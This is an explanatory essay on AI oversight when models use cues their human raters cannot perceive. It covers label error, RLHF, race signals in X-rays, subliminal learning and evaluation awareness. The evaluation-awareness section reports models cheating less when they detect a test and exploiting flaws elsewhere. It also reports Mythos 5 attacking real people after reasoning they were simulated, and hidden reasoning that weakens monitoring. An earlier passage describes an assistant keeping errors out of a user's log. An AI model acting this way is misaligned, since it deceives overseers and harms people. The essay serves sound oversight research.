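# Oversight when models use cues their human labelers cannot perceive

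## What raters see, what models see, and what a label records

Supervised learning is a way of building a computer program, called a model, from examples paired with answers. Each example is a case, such as an X-ray, a loan application or a chatbot's reply to a question, and each answer is a label. Training software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels, and the finished model then gives outputs for new, unlabelled cases. The labels very often come from people. A rater is anyone whose labels, scores or preferences developers use to train or check a model.

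Raters and models seldom have the same information about a case. A model may receive data that no one showed the rater, or use a pattern in an image that the rater looked at but missed. Such a feature is an unseen cue. Unseen cues matter for AI oversight because people use human judgment both to train many models and to check them, and a judgment can't account for what the person judging did not perceive.

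### A model that grades knee X-rays

Suppose a hospital wants software to grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint wears down. Its radiologists give each film a Kellgren–Lawrence grade from 0 to 4. *Accurate, automated classification of radiographic knee osteoarthritis severity* explains that the grade depends on narrowing of the joint space, bony outgrowths, hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage, and deformity. Developers train a model on the graded films to output the grade. The scale isn't quantitative, and even expert surgeons and radiologists differ in how they apply it.

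The radiologists look for those four signs. The model receives a number for every pixel, and nothing in its training confines it to the four signs. If some texture in the bone correlates with the disease, the model can use it even if no radiologist has ever noticed it. The central question is what a model learns when its labels come from people who see less than it does. It might learn the radiologists' habits, including their mistakes. It might judge the true state of the knee more accurately than they do. Or it might learn to predict what a radiologist will write down, using cues that have little to do with the state of the knee.

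### Criterion, label and prediction

The criterion is the true answer, or the later outcome, that a label ought to record. For the knee, it is the actual condition of the joint. The label is the grade the radiologist wrote, and the prediction is the grade the model outputs. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes the criterion, label and prediction as Y\*, Y and Ŷ. Data sets normally contain Y but not Y\*. For example, court records show who was arrested again but not who offended again, and hospital accounts show what a patient's care cost but not how much care the patient needed. When the label comes from a person, the difference between Y and Y\* is rater error.

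The criterion is partly a choice. A hospital that cares mainly about suffering might use pain rather than joint damage. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study that holds both radiologists' gradings and patients' own pain scores.

When developers report that a model is 90% accurate, they usually mean that its predictions agreed with raters' labels on 90% of the cases held back from training. Suppose the only question is whether a knee has arthritis, and the radiologist labels 90 films out of 100 correctly. A model that matches every label scores 100% against the labels but is right on only 90 films. A model that matches 90 of the labels scores 90%, but it could be right on anywhere from 80 to 100 films. It is right on all 100 if the ten labels it disagrees with are the ten the radiologist got wrong,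 and on 80 if they are all labels the radiologist got right.

Published figures are ambiguous in the same way. *Accurate, automated classification* cites an earlier knee model with an overall accuracy of 67% but only 11% on grade 1. These percentages alone can't show whether the model was bad at spotting early disease or radiologists assign grade 1 so inconsistently that nothing could predict it.

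*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) checked a sample of labels from a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many did not match the images. A program had assigned the labels by searching radiologists' written reports for keywords. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at 50 films for each label and accepted any finding that was at all plausible. By that standard, the label for an enlarged heart was correct on 70% of the films, though the collection's creators had estimated 100%. The label for emphysema, a lung disease, was correct on 14%, mostly because the program had confused the disease with air trapped under the skin, which has a similar name.

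Part of the gap comes from the reports themselves. Radiologists tend to write down what bears on the patient's immediate problem and leave out the rest, according to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*; in some reports, they write only that nothing has changed since last time. A model can still score well on such data because the test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels and contain the same faults, which is why Oakden-Rayner calls these problems silent. Large chest X-ray collections still draw their labels from reports, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, while collections labeled only by experts often hold fewer than 1,000 images.

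The usual way to improve labels is to add raters, because a single reader commonly sets the label and readers disagree a good deal. One study cited in *Key Technology Considerations* found that their agreement on various chest findings ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists review each of 1,100 chest films. A majority vote within panels raised agreement on all six findings they studied, and discussion resolved most of the remaining disputes. This method can correct one reader's slips but not an error that all six share, such as missing a fracture that doesn't show on the film.

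To measure correctness, researchers have to establish the criterion in some other way. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* did this with injured patients who had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan. The researchers treated the CT report as the truth and scored the radiologist's X-ray report and the AI's output on the same X-ray separately against it. The CT report is still a radiologist's reading, but of a much more detailed image. By contrast, in the study of dogs' and cats' X-rays discussed in the commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, the "ground truth" was the majority opinion of a group of readers that included the AI under test, which the commentary rightly calls circular.

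Label errors can also differ between social groups. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, points out that if doctors have long underdiagnosed some group of patients, a model that repeats the pattern will look accurate for that group. To catch such problems, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment they take from Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns remain. A knee model that predicted the radiologists' labels perfectly would still repeat every mistake they made.

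### Four kinds of cue

A cue is any feature of a case that carries information about the answer, or about how a rater will judge it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik built his "lens model" of judgment around cues, and *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates it with someone guessing a stranger's age. The true age is the criterion, which the observer can't perceive directly and has to infer from cues such as skin or hair. Brunswik called a cue's correlation with the true age its ecological validity, and its correlation with the guess its cue utilization. These can differ, since an observer might rely on clothes, which reveal little, and neglect hands, which reveal more. The correlation between the guesses and the true ages is the observer's achievement. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies the same model to nurses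 judging how much danger a patient is in.

A model has cues of its own, and its set only partly overlaps with the rater's.

Some cues are available to both raters and models. Grey hair, for example, helps both a person and an age-guessing app estimate someone's age. On the knee film, both can use a narrowed joint space.

Other cues reach only the rater. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a social worker deciding whether to investigate a report of child maltreatment, who has learned things over the phone that are missing from the model's administrative records. A radiologist who has read the referral letter is in a similar position. The label then partly reflects information the model never received, and that part is noise to the model unless another feature happens to correlate with that information.

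Cues available only to the model are of two kinds, which need different remedies. Sometimes the interface hides the cue. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can keep its error messages out of the log. The assistant has access to the whole system, but the user sees only the log, finds no errors and may conclude that the installation worked. A fuller display would fix that. In other cases, people cannot perceive the cue, so showing them more of the raw data does not help. A household carbon monoxide alarm, for example, detects a gas that nobody in the room can smell. In a scan, such a cue could be a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

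Raters can also fail to use cues that are in plain view. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which pedestrians walked past a clown on a unicycle without noticing, especially while talking on the phone. In the best-known test of radiologists, Drew and colleagues asked 24 of them to search CT scans for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those had looked straight at it. A later study is more telling because it used a real medical finding. Of 50 radiologists searching for nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass on the same scan. Hults and colleagues doubt that most experiments in this area isolate inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something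 else, from other lapses of attention, but the finding is missing from the label whichever lapse caused it.

"Unseen cue" refers to the last two groups, meaning any cue the model can use that the rater could not perceive, was not shown, or did not notice.

Raters can also respond to cues without knowing it. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, flashed artificial lesions over mammogram sections for half a second and had radiologists reproduce each shape from memory. Their answers leaned 13% of the way toward the shape they had seen just before. The task was very different from diagnosis, and only 13 radiologists completed it, but untrained students showed similar results. If the same bias affects real grading, it would be noise to a model that receives each film by itself, because the model can't see the order in which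 the radiologist read them. The problem is worse when the rater is influenced by something in the case itself, because the model can then learn the bias.

### Preferences, reward models and RLHF

Chatbot replies have no equivalent of the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and people are inconsistent when they score replies with numbers. Developers therefore show a rater two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that asking people about every reply a model produces in training would cost too much, so a second model, called the reward model, stands in for them. It learns from the raters' choices to score any reply.

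Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out the whole procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Finally the language model generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward replies that score well. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

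$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen over one with an equal score, and about an 88% chance if it leads by 2 points. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula includes the label (the rater's choice) and a prediction of it, but not the criterion, which is which reply is actually better. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective for this reason. With the knee model, a bad label does limited damage because the model only repeats the error. In RLHF, a second model is optimized against the prediction, so any feature that raters favor will earn reward, even if it is unrelated to quality.

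Several such features are well known. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win votes over answers whose information is about as good, and that some users may not read both replies carefully. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in a reply when it sounded assertive. Reward models learn these preferences. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that they often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness, and attributes much of this to raters' gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases.

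Not all language model training uses raters. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that now includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. In those cases the label very closely matches the criterion. Rater error remains a problem wherever nobody can write such a check, including for most questions about whether advice is sound or a long report is honest.

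### Scalable oversight

RLHF depends on people judging outputs accurately, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that their feedback may become unreliable once models surpass them. Scalable oversight, which some researchers prefer to call "amplified oversight", refers both to the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided and to the methods for doing so. Most proposed methods use AI to help the rater, for example by having one model criticize another's work or two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

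To test whether such methods work, someone has to know the right answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopts a design by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts judge the result only at the end.

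People already find some of this checking hard. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better for fact-checking AI outputs than using either alone. Over a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that adding human judgments to the AI's improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, which limits how much even a perfect way of combining the two could add. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

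## Cues that models pick up and people miss

Researchers have found cues that models pick up and people seem to miss in medical scans, photographs and the output of language models. The evidence that models can read these cues is stronger than the evidence that people can't. One successful experiment is enough to show that a model can read a cue, but showing that people can't requires a fair test of people, which most of these studies didn't run.

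### Race in medical images

Diagnostic software sometimes makes more errors for one racial group than for another, even when its only input is an X-ray. This is puzzling because radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in an X-ray. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) tested whether a model could find one. Researchers usually cite the work under the name of Judy Gichoya, first author of the 2022 journal version.

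The team trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from pixels alone. Most of the data were chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital (371,858 images of 65,079 patients); CheXpert, from Stanford (223,640 images of 64,740 patients); and one from Emory University in Atlanta (227,882 images of 113,818 patients). Smaller collections supplied chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

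They scored the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For Black patients, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient from another group. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was 0.95 to 0.99 when the test films came from the same collection as the training films, and 0.96 to 0.98 when they came from a different one. The weakest chest X-ray result was 0.89, for Asian patients at Emory. On chest CT, the AUC was 0.96 per scan and fell to 0.87 and 0.90 at other sites. On neck X-rays, it was 0.92. The preprint gives conflicting figures for mammograms (0.84 and 0.91) and hand X-rays (0.87 and 0.91), but all four are far above chance.

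The transfer between hospitals matters because a model can score well at one hospital by recognizing something local, such as the scanner in a clinic that serves mostly Black patients, but should then do poorly at other hospitals. Moreover, in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, patients of all races had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same procedures.

The team then tested the obvious explanations, some by trying to predict race from the suspected factor without the image, and others by removing the factor from the images.

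| Suspected factor | Test | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnostic labels alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Disease | Use only films with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest pixels, which hides the density of bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |

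None of these factors comes close to explaining the result. Predictions were also about equally accurate for men and women and across age groups. The team compared age groups to check whether the models were detecting the accumulated effects of poorer health and living conditions, which should show more clearly in older patients. But they tested these factors mostly one at a time, and they concede that a combination might explain more.

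They also couldn't find where in the image the information was. When they blanked out any one of nine equal squares of the chest film, the AUC (here for White patients against everyone else) stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. When they kept only one square, it ranged from 0.60 for the bottom middle square to 0.88 for the top middle one. Five radiologists examined heat maps of the regions that most influenced the model, and no region stood out. Covering the highlighted regions left the AUC above 0.86.

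The strangest results came from filtering the images into low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, and high frequencies, which carry edges and fine texture. Models trained on the low frequencies alone did well until the images were visibly blurred, while models trained on the high frequencies did well long after all recognizable structure was gone and the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the images were X-rays.

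Shrinking the images had surprisingly little effect. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 by 160 pixels, and prediction was still better than chance at 4 by 4. A 4-by-4 image has only sixteen brightness values, so any cue that survives at that size must be very coarse, such as which parts of the film are lighter. Noise and blur did more damage when the team added them only to the test images. The AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 with noise and between 0.64 and 0.72 with blur.

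The claim that people can't tell a patient's race from these images rests mainly on what radiologists know. None of the experiments that Banerjee and colleagues list asked radiologists to guess race from ordinary films. Without such a test, the evidence that they can't is weaker, and some might do a little better than chance, though it would be astonishing if they matched an AUC of 0.97. The filtered images are stronger evidence, because nobody can read race from a picture that looks like gray static.

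Banerjee and colleagues warn that a model could use race to misclassify every Black patient, and that radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell. This is slightly too strong, because a radiologist might notice a missed pneumonia on a particular film, but couldn't tell from the images that the missed cases all belong to Black patients. A hospital that records race could discover this by comparing error rates between groups, as the team recommends. However, errors in the diagnoses used to check the model would make this audit less reliable.

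The team is also doubtful about "colorblind" models, which developers build by removing features that reveal race. To remove the racial information from these films, the team had to degrade the images so badly that it expected diagnosis to suffer too.

### Detecting a cue and using it

A model detects a cue if someone can recover the cue from the model's output or from the numbers inside it, and uses the cue if changing only the cue would change the output. The race predictors did both, since they were trained to predict race. It is much harder to determine whether a model trained to find disease uses race.

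Banerjee and colleagues froze a network they had trained to find disease on chest X-rays and replaced its last layer, which turns internal features into diagnoses, with a new one trained to predict race. The modified network reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. A network trained to recognize individual patients reached 0.83. The researchers conclude that diagnostic models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

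The experiment supports only the first half of that conclusion. Suppose a diagnostic model has just two internal features, $h_1$, which measures cloudiness in the lung, and $h_2$, which tracks race. Its score for pneumonia is

$$s = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ belong to the original last layer. Training a new last layer to predict race will succeed if $h_2$ is present, whatever the value of $w_2$. If $w_2$ is zero, the model detects race but doesn't use it. In a real network, the information is spread over many features, so checking a single weight isn't enough to tell whether the model uses race.

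Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using two of the same collections. They found that swapping the last layer isn't enough to establish whether a model uses a patient's race. Disease models did have different error rates for different groups, but part of the difference came from who was in the test set. That part disappeared when the researchers resampled the test patients so that the groups were alike in age and disease prevalence.

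In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models for chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans, and concluded that disease classifiers use demographic cues as shortcuts. Correcting for the shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but often failed at new hospitals. The models that did best there tended to be those whose features encoded less demographic information.

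Some of the racial signal may come from how technicians take and process the x-rays. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that technical settings affected models' predictions of race, and that correcting for differences in those settings reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease in some groups. This fits the sixteen-pixel result fairly well but doesn't explain everything.

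The safest reading is that some diagnostic models sometimes use racial cues, and how much depends on the model and the data. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier model, built to judge osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, that could not identify race.

### Image features that mean nothing to people

By 2013, computer scientists knew that a change to the pixels of an ordinary photograph, too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier give a completely different answer. They call such an altered picture an adversarial example. Many regarded this as a malfunction, a sign that the classifier had learned something meaningless.

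Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the tiny changes alter patterns that really do predict what is in a photograph, and that people simply don't see them. Take two classes, which the label $y$ marks as +1 and −1, and let a feature $f(x)$ be any number computed from an image $x$. A feature is predictive but non-robust if

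$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

where $\delta$ ranges over all changes below some small size. On untouched images the feature tends to point to the right class. An opponent who can make small changes can turn it around.

To test the idea, they built a training set in which only these features could help much. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and trucks. For each photograph, they picked a class at random and slightly changed the pixels until an existing classifier assigned the photograph to that class. They then relabeled the photograph to match. The resulting data set looks badly mislabeled, with a dog labeled "cat" and a truck labeled "frog".

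A new classifier trained only on this set got 63% of ordinary, correctly labeled photographs right, compared with about 95% for training on the original set and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, the researchers always moved the label to the next class in the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. A person who learned from those pictures would learn the wrong name for dogs and every other class, but the classifier still got 44% of ordinary photographs right.

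The pictures contradicted their labels as far as any human could see, so the classifier must have learned from features that people don't perceive. This is a clever way to show that humans miss these features without having to test people.

Follow-up work has narrowed the claim without overturning the experiment. In a published discussion later in 2019, Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information had leaked into the random-label version, so part of the 63% may come from features that people can see. The leak did not explain the result in the harsher version. In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learned nothing useful about normal photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features lose most of their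 value for networks that learn in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. The features are predictive, but they seem much more useful for one style of training than for others.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Language models can pick up information from text in which people find none. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests how far the effect holds.

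The experiment uses two copies of a language model, a teacher and a student. The researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal, say wolves, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train the student on 10,000 of the surviving answers, without giving it the instruction about wolves. Then they ask the student about its favorite animal in fifty ways, a hundred times each.

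In one set of runs with a model called Qwen, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after. A person who read all 10,000 lists would find only digits. The information is in how often each digit appears, compared with how often it would appear if the same model had written the lists without the instruction. Other researchers traced the effect to the places where the two models would have chosen different digits, and found that it vanished when training skipped those places.

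Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally passed from teacher to student only when both were built on the same base model, the common starting point that developers adapt for different uses. The likely reason is that some digits and some animals happen to be linked inside a given base model, so training the student to produce the teacher's digits also pushes it toward wolves. In a model with different links, the same training would push the student toward something else or have no such effect.

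Nief and colleagues found that the effect is even more delicate. Their students learned through LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect depended strongly on the add-on's rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it can change the model. The share of wolf answers peaked at rank 32 and was back to about 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model instead.

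The effect also depended on the wording around the question. The student that answered "wolf" half the time did so when the prompt opened with the same line it had seen in training, which told it that it was Qwen. Without that line, it answered "wolf" 12.9% of the time. Preferences for some animals did not transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

"Artifact" seems a fair word for the models they tested, but it may not cover commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how that service trains models. The experiments also concern harmless preferences, and a finding about wolves is little evidence of how easily more complicated dispositions would pass between models. The experiments do establish that a person can inspect every item in a training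 set, find nothing wrong, and still be mistaken about what a model will learn from it.

### Telling a test from real use

Developers test language models partly by putting them in invented situations and observing what they do. A common test gives an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) an easy chance to cheat. The result is informative only if the agent would behave the same way with a real user. If the invented situation differs from real ones in a way the designers overlooked, the model may have a cue that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition of such cues evaluation awareness.

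In 2025, people were still better than models at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues mixed transcripts of both and asked which were which. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for a human comparison group. So people could perceive the cues in those tests when asked to look, and the test designers had presumably not looked hard enough.

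Models' recognition of tests also shows up in their internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes, simple formulas that extract a fact from this activity, on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the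 technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

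The 96% is striking, but it doesn't measure how well the model tells tests from real use. For that, one also needs to know how often the model has the same suspicion when the situation is real. The evidence that a suspicion provides is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{suspicion} \mid \text{test})}{P(\text{suspicion} \mid \text{real use})}$$

If a model also flagged 96% of real conversations as possible tests, the ratio of its flag rate in tests to its flag rate in real conversations would be 1, and its flags would not help distinguish the two. If it flagged 5% of real conversations, the ratio would be about 19.

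Models can also wrongly conclude that a situation is simulated, which can be dangerous. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In these cases, its reasoning about simulation looks more like an excuse than a correct reading of a cue.

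A model may recognize that it is being tested without acting on it, just as a model that can detect race in X-rays may not use it. Anthropic has tried to measure how much this recognition affects its own models' behavior. An AI investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity goes through test transcripts, and a judge scores how much awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high enough to connect the awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic doesn't say whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

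A more direct approach is to change the cue and watch the behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line at the top saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most other such tasks, yet it did exploit the flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds up, low cheating rates on such tests will be weaker evidence about real use than they appear to be.

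OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

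These results don't really conflict, because they concern different models and tasks. They do show that a model does not always behave better when it detects a test. Test results can overstate or understate how well a model normally behaves, depending on what the model infers the test is measuring.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same tests could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing can presumably also recognize that it is being tested without writing that down.

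*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, lists the main remedies for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Developers can make tests more like real use, keep material about tests out of training data, or suppress that awareness inside the model. Making tests more realistic is the most natural remedy, but it depends on someone knowing which details give a test away.

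### Reviewers with the same blind spot

As with the panels of radiologists who reviewed chest films, adding raters helps only if they don't all miss the same errors. If three raters each miss one error in five, independently, all three will miss a given error less than 1% of the time. But they will all miss it every time if none of them can perceive the evidence, and adding more raters with the same limitation won't help.

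Having another person look at the same material doesn't work well as a check on a model that uses cues people miss. A second radiologist is no more likely than the first to detect race in a chest film, and a second reader of the number lists will also see only numbers. If the designer of a test has overlooked a detail that reveals it is a test, a colleague who reads the transcript will probably overlook it too.

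In each of these cases, researchers needed additional information to find what people had missed, because examining the original material more closely would not have revealed it. Patients' own reports of their race revealed the cue in the X-rays. Correctly labeled photographs showed that the mislabeled training set had taught something real, and a comparison with the unmodified model located the signal in the digits. Records of real use serve the same purpose in tests of agents.

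Some cues that people miss are valid signs of what the model is meant to judge, and a model that did not use them would be less accurate. Banerjee and colleagues cite work in which models estimated blood pressure problems and smoking from photographs of the retina, and a model trained on patients' own pain scores found signs of knee pain that radiologists' grades had missed.

Other cues are accidents of where the data came from. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on features such as text markers at the edge of the film, and did much worse at hospitals they hadn't trained on. People could see these markers but hadn't thought of them as part of the image.

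Testing a model at another hospital is a good way to expose accidents of that kind, but it can't show that a cue is fit to use. The race cue worked almost as well at other hospitals, but few doctors would want a pneumonia model to rely on it.

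## Privileged information: learning when teacher and student see different things

Machine learning already has a theory of training with unequal information, though researchers built it for roughly the opposite of the case that causes trouble in oversight. Privileged information is anything developers have while they train a model but that the finished model must do without. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist set out the framework in *A new learning paradigm* (2009). Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs of a case $x$ and a label $y$. Theirs uses triples,

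$$(x_1, x_1^*, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, x_n^*, y_n)$$

in which a "teacher" supplies the extra description $x^*$ of each training case. The "student", the model that people will eventually use, has to predict $y$ from $x$ alone. (The star marks privileged information here and is unrelated to the star on Y\*, the criterion.)

Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting a patient's condition three weeks after surgery. The input $x$ is the patient's record from before the operation. For past patients, the hospital also has $x^*$, which covers what went wrong during the operation and how symptoms developed afterwards. In another example, $x$ is a biopsy image and $x^*$ is the pathologist's written report. A set of slides on the 2009 paper, Gavrilov (2012), *SVM+*, describes a third example, in which an expert wrote poetic descriptions of handwritten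 fives and eights to help a program tell them apart. The descriptions became 21 numbers for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness.

In all of these, the labels are true, or at least come from nature. Vapnik and Izmailov also assume that the teacher produces $x^*$ by looking at $x$, so $x^*$ contains nothing about the case that $x$ lacks. This assumption fits the pathologist, who redescribes the pixels in more useful terms. It doesn't really fit their surgery example, since a complication during the operation isn't in the record from the day before.

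### SVM+ and the argument for faster learning

The first method for using $x^*$ extends the support vector machine, or SVM. An SVM sorts cases into two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, by placing a flat boundary between them with the widest possible gap on either side. The boundary is where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, with $w$ a list of weights on the features and $b$ a constant. Real data seldom split cleanly, so each training example gets a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which it falls short of the gap. Training solves

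$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

where $C$ sets how heavily slack counts. An example with no slack is easy, and one with slack above 1 is on the wrong side of the boundary.

With $n$ examples, the method has to estimate $n$ slacks as well as the weights, so it has more unknowns than examples. If an oracle supplied the right slacks in advance, the gap between the method's error and the best achievable error would shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate this as the difference between needing 320 examples and needing 100,000. The faster rate is a theorem, but they call it a guess that the number of unknowns explains it.

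No teacher can supply slacks, so SVM+ estimates them from the privileged information:

$$\xi_i = w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*$$

Training substitutes this short formula for the $n$ separate unknowns in the problem above, adds a penalty on the size of $w^*$, and finds both sets of weights together. When training ends, the developers discard the formula and keep the boundary.

If a healthy 40-year-old does badly because the surgeon nicked an artery, an ordinary SVM may shift its boundary toward treating healthy 40-year-olds as high risks. SVM+ can learn to give cases with a nicked artery a lot of slack and leave the boundary where it was. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) describes this as learning which examples are easy and which are hard. In the paper's own variant, examples that an SVM can't classify from $x^*$ have little influence on the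 student, on the assumption that the student couldn't classify them from $x$ either.

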